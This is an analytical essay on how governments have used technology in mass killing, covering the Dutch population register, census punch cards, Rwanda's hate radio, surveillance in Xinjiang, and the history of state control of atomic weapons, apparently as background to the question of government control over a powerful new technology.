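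Democracies continued to kill colonial subjects after 1900. Rummel lists American massacres in the Philippines, British concentration camps in South Africa and French killings in Algeria. During the war of 1899 to 1902, British forces in South Africa burned Boer farms and put women and children in camps, where tens of thousands died, mostly of disease. The campaigner Emily Hobhouse publicised the conditions, opposition politicians attacked the policy in Parliament, and the government sent a commission of inquiry. Death rates in the Boer camps then fell. Many thousands of Black Africans also died in separate camps, but they received far less attention. A free press and a parliamentary opposition can save people who have no vote, but here they acted late and mainly for white victims.

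Rummel argued that such cases support his principle, because officials acted in secret and used censorship and lies to conceal what they did. During the Second World War, for example, the British government told Parliament that its bombers were attacking military targets in Germany, although its policy was to destroy workers' homes. He also accepted that a democracy's armed forces and intelligence services can hold nearly absolute power within their own domain during a war.

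Secrecy doesn't explain every case, though, because a public that knows its government is killing foreigners may approve. American newspapers reported the burning of Tokyo within days, and President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima himself.

The political scientist Alexander Downes, who studied wars between states since 1816, found that democracies were no less likely than other governments to target civilians, and more likely to do so in long wars of attrition. Downes argued that governments target civilians when they are desperate to win and to limit their own losses. Elections may add to this pressure, because voters care more about their own soldiers than about enemy civilians.

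The vote does not guarantee safety either. In 1989 Sri Lanka's elected government was close to defeat by the JVP, a Marxist movement supported mainly by members of the Sinhalese majority. The government let the army act without restraint, and death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people within months, according to Harff. Many of them were young Sinhalese from poor villages, people whose votes the government needed. This is the pattern that Valentino and colleagues describe, although Sri Lanka still held elections.

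So the protection is strongest for citizens at home in peacetime, and weaker for foreigners, excluded minorities and supporters of a dangerous rebellion. A democratic government with exclusive use of a powerful technology would face the least resistance to using it against the last three groups.

### When democracies fall

Institutions can protect people only while they last. The legal scholar David Kopel uses this point to argue against strict gun control in *Guns Kill People, and Tyrants with Gun Monopolies Kill the Most*. He estimates that the United States had at most 745,000 more gun murders in the twentieth century than it would have had at European rates, and compares this with 87.1 million people killed by European governments. He argues that a country certain to remain a democracy could safely disarm its citizens, but that nobody can be certain about the next fifty or hundred years,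 since even the Roman Republic fell after almost five centuries.

Kopel's European total is too high. He attributes 46.7 million of Rummel's 61.9 million Soviet killings to Europe, but then adds all 61.9 million. By his own method, the total should be about 72 million. Using Ellman's figure for the Soviet Union would reduce it to under 30 million, which is still many times the number of gun murders.

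Kopel's evidence that no country is immune is weaker. He counts only eight of the world's 196 nations as both independent and free for the whole century: Australia, Canada, Iceland, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. But a country fails this test if it was a colony or under foreign occupation at any time in the century. Denmark and Norway fail because Germany invaded them, although their own elected governments did not become dictatorships. Kopel also names 24 other countries that have had free governments since independence.

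He also describes the Germany of 1900 as a progressive democracy. It had an elected parliament, but the Kaiser chose the chancellor, whom parliament could not dismiss. German democracy was about fourteen years old when Hitler destroyed it, so its fall is better evidence about new democracies than about old ones.

Established democracies in rich countries have seldom collapsed. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Vanessa Boese and colleagues reported in 2021, however, that democracies had gone through 59 periods of sustained decline since 1993, 36 of which had ended in democratic breakdown. In the late 2010s, the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which rates political systems using expert judgements, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy,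 although Hungary was by then far richer than Argentina had been in 1975. But Hungary's government did not go on to massacre its citizens, and the loss of democracy is usually far from enough to cause mass killing.

V-Dem's figures also show a broad decline in democracy. According to *State of the world 2023* (2024), which uses its data, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023 and only 18 more democratic. For 2024, V-Dem counted 45 countries becoming more autocratic. Weighted by population, the average level of democracy in 2023 was no higher than in 1985. The country counts include countries that were never democracies, and 19 of the 42 had begun to decline soon after becoming more democratic, so the counts don't measure how likely an old democracy is to collapse.

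Even so, Kopel is right that small risks accumulate. A democracy with a half-percent chance of breaking down each year would have about a 22 percent chance of breaking down within fifty years. The chance of mass killing would be lower, since most autocracies do not commit it, but higher than one would guess from the country's peaceful present.

Kopel's remedy of armed citizens is more doubtful. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) examined popular uprisings that sought to overthrow a government or break away from it. Governments killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of them, and mass killing was less likely when the resistance was nonviolent, perhaps partly because peaceful protesters pose less of a physical threat to rulers. Kopel's best examples are the revolts at Sobibor and Treblinka, where prisoners with stolen weapons helped put the death camps out of operation. Those prisoners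 had little to lose by resisting, because the guards were going to kill them anyway. People whose government has not yet decided to kill them have more to lose by taking up arms.

Another of Kopel's examples applies more directly to powerful technologies because it involves records whose compilers could not choose who would inherit them. The Weimar Republic compiled registers of gun owners, which the Nazis later used to confiscate weapons. German occupiers did the same with French registers after 1940.

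If a government had exclusive use of a powerful technology, its successors would inherit it without facing rivals who also had it. Safety rules would leave them little that they could not enact themselves. A future dictator could also seize the technology from private companies, but would first have to overcome any resistance from their owners and employees.

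## How much did technology add to state killing?

Technology helped some governments find their victims, but it is harder to tell how much it raised the number they killed. In Cambodia and Rwanda, the sites of two of the twentieth century's most intense mass killings, many killers used hand tools. The best evidence that technical capacity matters comes from population records, which officials usually created for ordinary purposes before anyone used them to select people for deportation or murder.

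### The Dutch register

By the late 1930s, the Netherlands was building a population register that would follow each resident "from cradle to grave". Its designers wanted to simplify local administration and help social research. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes how the register became a tool of persecution. After the German invasion of 1940, J. L. Lentz, the official in charge of population registration, quickly adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Roma. He also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge.

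In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Nazi who governed the occupied Netherlands, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Hardly anyone refused, according to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006). Of the 160,820 people who registered, the occupiers classed 140,001 as Jews. Clerks copied their details into the population register and sent the forms to Lentz's office in The Hague. Typists there made two copies of a card index of Jews, one for the German agency that selected people for deportation. The work took months, so the German security police also made municipalities hand over their own lists.

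Officials stamped a "J" on Jews' identity cards. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-education website, any Dutch policeman or German guard could then tell whether a passer-by was Jewish. Deportation trains began running in July 1942.

About 74 percent of Jews in the Netherlands did not survive the occupation, compared with 38 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France, according to Griffioen and Zeller's *The Netherlands*. The historian J. C. H. Blom thought the efficient Dutch bureaucracy was the decisive reason for the difference, above all because of its nearly complete register and identity cards. Belgium and France kept less thorough records.

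Croes and Peter Tammes tested such explanations by comparing 306 Dutch municipalities. Officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, yet the share who survived ranged from 20 percent in the province of Drenthe to 56 percent in Zeeland. In the larger Jewish communities, fewer people survived where more of the local police were pro-German. Croes thinks the fierce hunt for Jews in hiding was a likely cause of the high Dutch death toll. The German police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 people in hiding in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium, although similar numbers had hidden in each country. A group of 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties arrested about 8,370 Jews in Amsterdam, some of them in hiding.

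Croes's conclusion that registration cannot explain the low Dutch survival rate goes too far. A cause that was the same in every town can't explain why towns differed, but it could still have raised the death rate in all of them. By Croes's figures, every Dutch province had a lower survival rate than Belgium's average of 60 percent. That fits Blom's explanation, but also any other nationwide cause, such as the type of occupation. Good records were also not necessary for a high death rate. In Antwerp, only 35 percent of Jews survived, a lower rate than in six of the eleven Dutch provinces.

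Griffioen and Zeller attribute the difference between the countries mainly to how the Germans ruled them. In the Netherlands the German police controlled the deportations almost alone and relied on deception, such as issuing tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and later cancelling them. In Belgium they carried out violent raids from the start, which frightened the remaining Jews into hiding. More than 90 percent of Belgium's Jews were immigrants or refugees, many of whom had already fled persecution. The French government at Vichy helped the Germans at first, and ordinary French police arrested two-thirds of the Jews deported from France. But in October 1942, after protests from the churches, the Vichy government refused to continue mass arrests.

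Griffioen and Zeller do not list the Dutch register among their causes. But a system of individual summonses and exemptions works much better when officials know everyone's name and address, so the German police's methods and the register probably reinforced each other.

As further evidence of the register's importance, Seltzer and Anderson report that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest that many of the refugees had avoided registering. Croes's results make this doubtful, because almost everyone seems to have registered, and outside Amsterdam German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews.

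The register probably raised the death toll, since it made it harder for people to disappear, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the German police. Denmark shows how much depended on who controlled the records. Danish municipalities had kept population registers since 1924, but the Danish government refused to introduce anti-Jewish laws. When the Germans tried to round up the country's Jews in October 1943, other Danes helped about 7,000 of them escape by boat to Sweden, and well over 90 percent of Denmark's Jews survived the war.

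### Punch cards and census data

A similar dispute concerns the machines that processed German census data. A punch card stores a person's details as a pattern of holes, so a machine can sort and count thousands of people in an hour. Dehomag, the German subsidiary of the American company IBM, supplied the equipment for Germany's censuses of 1933 and 1939. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* recounts that German statisticians welcomed the new Nazi government's interest in their work, and that one of them, Friedrich Zahn, called the government "statistics-friendly".

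The journalist Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that IBM's management in New York knowingly supplied the Nazis, and that its machines helped them identify Jews, run the railways and manage camp labour. IBM replied that the Nazi authorities had taken control of Dehomag, its German subsidiary, before and during the war. Many historians accepted that IBM had profited from Nazi business but doubted that its machines had much effect on the number of deaths. Typists did most of the work even on the Dutch index of Jews. In occupied Soviet territory, German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews without using a census, relying instead on local police and neighbours to identify them.

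Operators can also limit how useful a machine is to the state. Seltzer and Anderson list René Carmille, who ran the French statistical service, among the officials who proposed new data collections that put vulnerable people at risk. But Black describes him as a saboteur who made sure his punch-card machines never tabulated the answers identifying Jews. The Germans arrested Carmille in 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp. If Black is right, one well-placed official kept an important tool from the persecutors.

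The Holocaust accounts for six of the ten cases of misuse or attempted misuse in Seltzer and Anderson's survey. The others are the American government's treatment of Native Americans, Stalin's deportations of minorities, the internment of Japanese Americans and the Rwandan genocide. Some of the methods were simple. In 1884, officials on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona gave each man a numbered brass tag whose shape showed his tribe, and punished anyone who failed to wear it. An officer looking for poachers could walk down a line and pick out the men he wanted by their tags.

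Seltzer and Anderson chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so their survey can't show how often population records lead to abuse. Its most useful distinction is between types of data. National totals are little help to someone planning a round-up, while names and addresses are clearly dangerous. Counts for small areas, such as a village or a city block, fall in between, because soldiers can use them to decide where to search even though they don't name anyone.

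The US Census Bureau helped the government remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast in 1942 and hold them in camps. The bureau published its first figures on Japanese Americans two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It later gave the army maps showing how many lived on each block, and sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help with the removal. The law protected individual census answers, but the bureau's director was willing to let defence officials check them even before Congress suspended that protection.

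In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson found no definitive proof that the Census Bureau had released names, but in 2007 they reported that it had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943.

The internment shows an elected government using ordinary records to target a minority within weeks, though it was not a mass killing. The officials in Seltzer and Anderson's twentieth-century cases seem to have acted more often from ambition or professional pride in showing what their data could do, and few seem to have acted mainly from ideology or fear.

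### Killing with simple tools

The Khmer Rouge killed more than a million of Cambodia's nearly 8 million people while dismantling much of the country's technology. They emptied the cities, abolished money and made people dig canals by hand. Executioners often used hoes and clubs to save bullets. The staff of the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh photographed prisoners and filed their confessions, but most victims died in the countryside from execution, hunger, disease or overwork. Local officials found former soldiers and civil servants by making people write their life stories. They also controlled the communal kitchens and could withhold food from anyone who disobeyed.

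In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. Civilians mainly used machetes and clubs. The militias were better armed. They and other armed groups probably did most of the killing, although they were a small share of the killers.

Rwanda also had a population register. In the 1930s Belgian colonial officials used it to fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi, which had been looser categories, and identity cards still showed these categories in 1994. Local offices sent the capital monthly population reports broken down by ethnicity. Seltzer and Anderson write that the genocide's organisers used the register to plan and carry out killings, though they acknowledge that nobody has established its role in detail.

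The effect of radio is easier to measure. RTLM, a popular station founded by Hutu extremists with close ties to the government, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how many people RTLM's broadcasts drew into the violence, using the fact that Rwanda's hills block radio signals. Two neighbouring villages could be equally far from a transmitter, but a hill might leave one of them without reception.

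The study covered 1,065 villages. It used maps of the terrain to calculate the share of each village that RTLM could reach, and measured participation by the number of people prosecuted for violent crimes in the genocide. The basic equation is:

log(*h*) = β*r* + controls

Here *h* is the number of people prosecuted in a village, *r* is the share of the village with reception, and β is the effect of reception. The study controlled for altitude and distance from the transmitter, among other factors, and compared villages only with others in the same commune (local district). Yanagizawa-Drott estimated β at about 0.5, so a village with full reception had roughly 65 percent more participants than one with none. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a government station with much less extreme broadcasts, had no detectable effect.

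More people also joined militia violence when villages within 10 kilometres had good reception. Including these indirect effects, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 10 percent of the people prosecuted. The share of deaths could be higher or lower. The indirect effects account for about 16,000 of the 51,000, but the study's margin of error allows them to be only about a quarter as strong as estimated.

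Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception at home is a poor guide to who was listening. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, notes that people in the region took radios to the fields and listened together in bars. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell his neighbours the news. Danning also removed reception from the statistical model and found that, with or without it, the model correctly identified which of two villages had more participants about 64 percent of the time.

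Neither objection rules out an effect of the size Yanagizawa-Drott found. If people without reception heard the broadcasts elsewhere, the study would probably understate RTLM's influence. And a modest effect may barely improve predictions when villages differ for many other reasons.

There are other reasons for doubt. In 2017 the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed Yanagizawa-Drott's data by commune and found no significant link between radio reception and killing. However, averaging over a commune hides the differences between neighbouring villages on which the original design depends. The measure of participation may also be unreliable. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (2022), which matches records from about 1.6 million trials, describes the court data in earlier studies as incomplete and less precise.

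In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus rejected the view that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide and argued that its effects depended on other circumstances. Most of the 210 perpetrators he interviewed had joined because local people recruited them in person, and RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Radio may have had more effect on when the violence began, since Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) found that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas that RTLM covered. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is right, about nine in ten participants would have taken part without the station.

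### Scott's four conditions

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott explained why technical capacity is dangerous in some states and harmless in others. He studied huge government schemes that ended in disaster, such as Soviet collective farming and the forced resettlement of millions of Tanzanians into planned villages, and argued that the worst combined four conditions.

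The state had made society what Scott called "legible", using maps, registers, fixed surnames and standard measures to see who lived where and what they owned. Its leaders believed in "high modernism", an excessive confidence that experts could redesign society scientifically. The state was authoritarian, so it was willing and able to impose the design by force. Finally, civil society was too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or colonial rule.

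Technology contributes mainly to legibility, which Scott did not consider harmful in itself. A government needs much the same information to vaccinate children as to conscript their parents. Elected Dutch governments had made their society legible before the German occupiers brought force and their own ideology. In February 1941 the occupiers also crushed a general strike against the persecution of Jews, which deterred resistance for a long time, according to Griffioen and Zeller.

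Scott's theory fits famines better than massacres, because he was writing about plans to improve people's lives, and the organisers of the Rwandan genocide intended to kill the Tutsi. He also chose cases that had ended in disaster, so they can't show how often the four conditions lead to one.

His book does suggest that better technology could sometimes save lives, because officials who see the country only through simplified records may believe they know far more than they do. Satellite images of the fields, for example, might have exposed the false harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward, though they would not have helped the villagers if Mao did not want to know.

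### Surveillance in Xinjiang

The most extensive recent test of digital surveillance is in Xinjiang, the region of western China that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. After riots and deadly attacks, the authorities began a campaign in 2017 in which they detained perhaps a million people or more without trial. China calls the camps vocational training centres and says it closed them in 2019. Xinjiang's prosecutors also charged more than half a million people with crimes between 2017 and 2021. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, and said in 2024 that many of the laws and policies behind them remained in force.

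The police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app and found that it prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or had certain messaging programs on their phones. According to an internal document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and arrested another 706. Without such a system, officials would have found it very hard to choose so many people so quickly for behaviour that was mostly legal.

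The campaign also needed an enormous workforce. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs in a single year, and the government sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with local families. A leaked list from Karakax county shows that neighbourhood officials supplied much of the information about detainees, such as who prayed and who wore a veil. Some of the automated searches found little. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that police in Ürümqi, the regional capital, had searched 1.2 million phones for banned files and found matches on about 1,400. More than half of the matching files appeared to be ordinary religious material.

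People have died in custody in Xinjiang, but researchers have found no evidence of mass killing there. Surveillance may make indiscriminate massacres less likely, because a government that can identify its opponents has less reason to attack whole villages. The political scientist Anita Gohdes found that the Syrian government's killings during the civil war were more targeted in places with internet access than in places without it. A government can therefore use digital surveillance to dominate a population with fewer deaths than Stalin or Mao caused. In Xinjiang this still required a great many officials, but AI could greatly reduce the number needed.

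## What did governments do with atomic and biological weapons?

The United States used atomic bombs on two cities within a month of its first successful test. No government has used one in war since. The Soviet Union helped to write a treaty banning biological weapons, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Atomic and biological weapons are the closest precedents for government control of a dangerous technology, because governments created them and mostly kept them from everyone else.

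### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Rummel's argument that officials in a democracy might leak a plan for mass killing assumes that they know about it. Hardly anyone in the huge workforce that built the atomic bomb knew what the work was for. Dwight Macdonald wrote in *The Bomb* (1945), an essay for his magazine *politics*, that none of the 125,000 construction and factory workers knew what they were making, and that only three of the crew that bombed Hiroshima knew what they were carrying. He asked what "democracy" could mean if citizens could build such a weapon unknowingly, with no chance to stop it.

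Some of the people who knew about the bomb objected. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed *The Franck Report* (1945), named after their chairman, James Franck. They argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because scientists everywhere understood the basic physics and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. After that, they said, only an international agreement could protect American cities, and other countries would not trust a government that had prepared such a weapon in secret and released it on a city without warning. The scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If the United Nations and the American public then approved, they would have accepted its use against Japan.

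The Franck Report also argued that the United States should delay the first explosion even if an international agreement was hopeless. An arms race would then be inevitable and would start the morning after that explosion, so waiting would give the United States time to build up its stock of bombs. The report said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949.

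Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. The physicist Arthur Compton had attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. A panel of senior scientists then concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, and on 21 June the committee advising Stimson recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The scientists also wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, according to the Science Panel's report (1945). President Truman told Stalin only that he had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

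Truman seems to have decided very little. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the project was running by itself when Truman inherited it and that he was content to leave it to his subordinates. Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman* says that his one real decision before the attacks was to support Stimson in taking Kyoto off the target list. Truman misunderstood this as a choice between a city and a military base, and probably did not learn that Hiroshima was a city until two days after the attack. By then the Nagasaki mission was under way, and nobody had told him about it. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki attack, he ordered the bombing to stop.

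This is an inference about what Truman believed. He wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be purely military, but a sceptic could read the entry as self-deception or as written for posterity. If Wellerstein is right, the only elected official with authority over the bomb did not understand what he was authorising. The case also counts slightly in favour of accountable government, because Truman was able to stop the attacks with a single order once he understood.

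### International ownership and the American monopoly

Truman said that the United States would act as "trustees" of the new force. J. D. Bernal, a communist physicist based in Britain, replied in his essay "Everybody's Atom" that all humanity should control it. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* quotes his explanation that the public lacked enthusiasm because people knew little about how atoms behave but had "considerable experience of the behavior of men". But Bernal's distrust of governments was selective. In a later essay, included in Bernal and Cornforth's *Science for Peace and Socialism* (2025), he treated the Soviet Union as the centre of world socialism.

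Freda Kirchwey, the editor of *The Nation*, distrusted both national governments and companies. In *One World or None*, Kirchwey (1945) called Truman's policy "power politics raised to a cosmic degree", but she also thought it had become too dangerous to let private business control atomic energy. She wanted public ownership within each country and a world government with final control. Within two months, *The Nation* was calling world government unfeasible.

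The first detailed plan, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, came from a committee under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the TVA. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered a simple ban on atomic weapons, enforced by international inspectors, and unanimously concluded that it would fail. Making fuel for power stations involves most of the same work as making bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to know as much as the operators, question people of every rank and keep track of scientists. The committee doubted that qualified people would take such a dreary job. Worse, each government would fear that its rivals were cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

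Their solution was to bar countries from doing the dangerous work. An international authority would own or run the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and leave safer research to countries and companies. The existence of a national plant would then be a warning, so nobody would have to guess its purpose. The scheme depended on the physical fact that nobody could make a bomb without starting from uranium.

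Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) added swift punishment for violators, and no country could use its United Nations veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working. Baruch admitted that a country that seized one of the proposed international authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

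The Soviet Union instead wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's rule on the veto made agreement harder, but a softer proposal might have failed too. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, and they already had a bomb project.

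At home, meanwhile, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which combined almost every degree of government control. It restricted information, required licences for trade in uranium, made the government the owner of all bomb material and of every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon, and banned private production outside small research facilities. Companies could still run the government's plants under contract. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* reported that some private interests accepted a government monopoly of bombs but not government control of atomic energy. They partly got their way in 1954, when Congress let companies own reactors under licence. The weapons stayed with the government, so a government can keep exclusive use of the most dangerous part of a technology without monopolising the rest.

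The Act gave this monopoly to five civilian commissioners, whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. A military liaison committee could appeal the commission's decisions to the president. But the Act did not mention the use of nuclear weapons, as *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (The President and the Bomb) points out, so in practice the president alone decided whether to use them.

Truman used this power to keep the bombs away from his generals. When they asked for access during the Berlin airlift in July 1948, he told them that the bomb was not a military weapon and was for wiping out "women and children and unarmed people". He gave the armed forces a few bombs in 1951, during the Korean War. Alex Wellerstein believes this was part of an unspoken bargain for military support while Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur (reported in Ross 2026, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's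 The Most Awful Responsibility*). President Eisenhower later gave the military most of the stockpile and authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

### The nuclear ledger

| Against state control | Size |
|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 150,000 to 220,000 deaths by the end of 1945 |
| Nuclear testing | More than 500 explosions in the atmosphere; perhaps 430,000 cancer deaths by 2000 |
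| US radiation experiments on people | Nearly 4,000 between 1944 and 1974, most of them with small doses |
| The Kyshtym accident, 1957 | More than 10,000 people moved from their homes; deaths unknown |
| Close calls | At least 13 between 1962 and 2002 |

| For state control | Size |
|---|---|
| Use in war since Nagasaki | None in 81 years |
| Private nuclear weapons | None that anyone knows of |
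| Countries with nuclear weapons | 9, where President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |

The range for the two cities is the sum of separate estimates for each city, which the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga reproduces. The City of Hiroshima estimates that about 350,000 people were present, including Korean conscripts and American prisoners of war, and that roughly 140,000 of them died. These figures include only deaths up to December 1945. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (2017), a Japanese and American institute that studies the survivors, reports that among those who had been within 2.5 kilometres of the explosions, leukaemia was later about twice as common as normal and other cancers were about 10 percent more common.

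The toll from testing is much less certain. The figure of 430,000 comes from a 1991 study by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. The estimate depends on the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even when the dose is tiny. This holds fairly well among the bomb survivors, but the average person's dose from fallout, even at its peak in 1963, was about a twentieth of natural background radiation. A very small risk spread over 3 billion people can still mean many deaths, though nobody can identify the victims.

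People near the test sites received far more radiation. In 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb at Bikini in the Marshall Islands, nearly a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout covered the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, where children played in the white powder, and American forces took two days to evacuate it. Fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. The islanders lived in a territory run by the United States and the fishermen were on the open sea, and neither group could vote in American elections.

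The American radiation experiments were small by comparison, but they show that a civilian agency can hide abuses. Between 1945 and 1947, government-funded doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, and almost none knew what they were receiving. In 1947 an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission ordered that documents about such experiments stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. A committee appointed by President Clinton published the full record in 1995, after Eileen Welsome, a New Mexico newspaper reporter, had traced several of the plutonium patients.

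At Kyshtym in the Urals, the cooling system failed in a tank of radioactive waste from the Soviet plutonium plant, and the tank exploded. The authorities moved some villagers within days and others only after many months, without explaining why. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in the West in 1976, but the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. The CIA had also known about the accident for years without disclosing it.

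In a 2014 study, Chatham House, a British research institute, counted close calls with nuclear weapons. In 1979 someone at the American air defence headquarters loaded a training tape, and screens showed a simulated full-scale Soviet attack as if it were real. In September 1983 sunlight on high clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he was not certain.

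### How much of it was luck?

No private group has built a nuclear bomb, and luck probably had little to do with that. Making the material for a bomb takes large plants that are hard to hide, and governments kept control of most of the material they made. At least one private group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, wanted a nuclear weapon and never came close. Governments prevented private bombs mainly by guarding materials, which a government can do without building an arsenal.

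The number of nuclear countries also stayed small for identifiable reasons. Kennedy gave his figure in 1963 as a warning, to win support for limits on testing, and governments acted on it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build the bomb and let inspectors check their nuclear plants. The United States and the Soviet Union also protected their allies and pressed several of them to abandon their own projects. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. These examples show governments restraining other governments, but they provide little evidence of how well any government restrains itself.

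The long absence of nuclear war is much weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had a 44 percent chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without it:

0.99^81 ≈ 0.44

If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 3.5 percent, the chance of avoiding one since 1945 would still have been about one in eighteen. The record therefore rules out very high risks, such as 10 percent a year, but doesn't show whether the system is safe or fairly dangerous. The record is also biased, because after a large enough nuclear war few people would be left to examine it.

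The close calls can support either view. Petrov was supposed to report what the system showed, and another officer might have done so. But his superiors would still have had to believe the report and decide to launch, so his decision was one safeguard among several. The bomb accidents are harder to dismiss. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of its two hydrogen bombs from exploding.

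Wellerstein gives part of the credit for the long peace to Truman, who refused to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon when the United States could have used it with little fear of retaliation. Others credit deterrence, since from the 1950s each side could destroy the other. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is reassuring about the next eighty years, because the first depends on who is in office and the second fails if a warning system gives a convincing false alarm.

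How one judges governments' record with nuclear weapons depends mostly on how likely nuclear war was, which the death toll doesn't show. Suppose a full nuclear war would kill 300 million people and that its chance has been only one in a thousand each year. The expected toll is then 300,000 people a year, more than died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. If the risk was really that high, state control of the bomb has been a very dangerous gamble, even though no nuclear war has happened so far. But state control has to be compared with the alternatives. Private ownership of nuclear weapons would hardly have been safer, and the international authority proposed in 1946 was never created.

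### Scarry on nuclear weapons and democracy

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons damaged democracy even without being fired. To fight a conventional war, a president needed the consent of many people. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and soldiers had to agree to fight. Scarry reads even the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military power through the population so that no leader could go to war alone.

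Scarry argues that nuclear weapons remove the constraints that Congress and the army place on war. One person can order the deaths of millions before Congress has time to debate it, and so few people are needed to carry out the order that an army can't prevent it by refusing to march. She quotes Richard Nixon, who told reporters in 1974 that he could go into his office, pick up the telephone, and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. She also notes that Congress has not formally declared war since the Second World War, and concludes that people must choose between these weapons and democracy.

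Her argument about war in general is weak. American presidents fought without declarations of war long before 1945, in the Philippines and Haiti for example. The wars in Korea and Vietnam used conventional weapons and hundreds of thousands of conscripts, and Congress funded both wars and chose not to insist on a declaration. A more likely cause is the large permanent army that the United States kept after 1945, which lets a president start a war before asking anyone for troops.

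Her argument is stronger for nuclear attack itself. Even here, a critic can reply that the president's sole authority is a policy, which Congress could change. Speed matters if enemy missiles are already in the air, but a president who wants to strike first has time to ask Congress. In 2016 Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The bill has never passed. The president keeps this authority more because Congress has failed to act than because of the weapon itself, although members may find it easier to leave such a decision to somebody else.

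It is also far from clear that more democracy would have meant less killing. Sole presidential authority to use nuclear weapons began as Truman's way of restraining the military. In a Gallup poll of August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. A vote by Americans would have made the decision to bomb more legitimate, but it would have excluded the people of Hiroshima.
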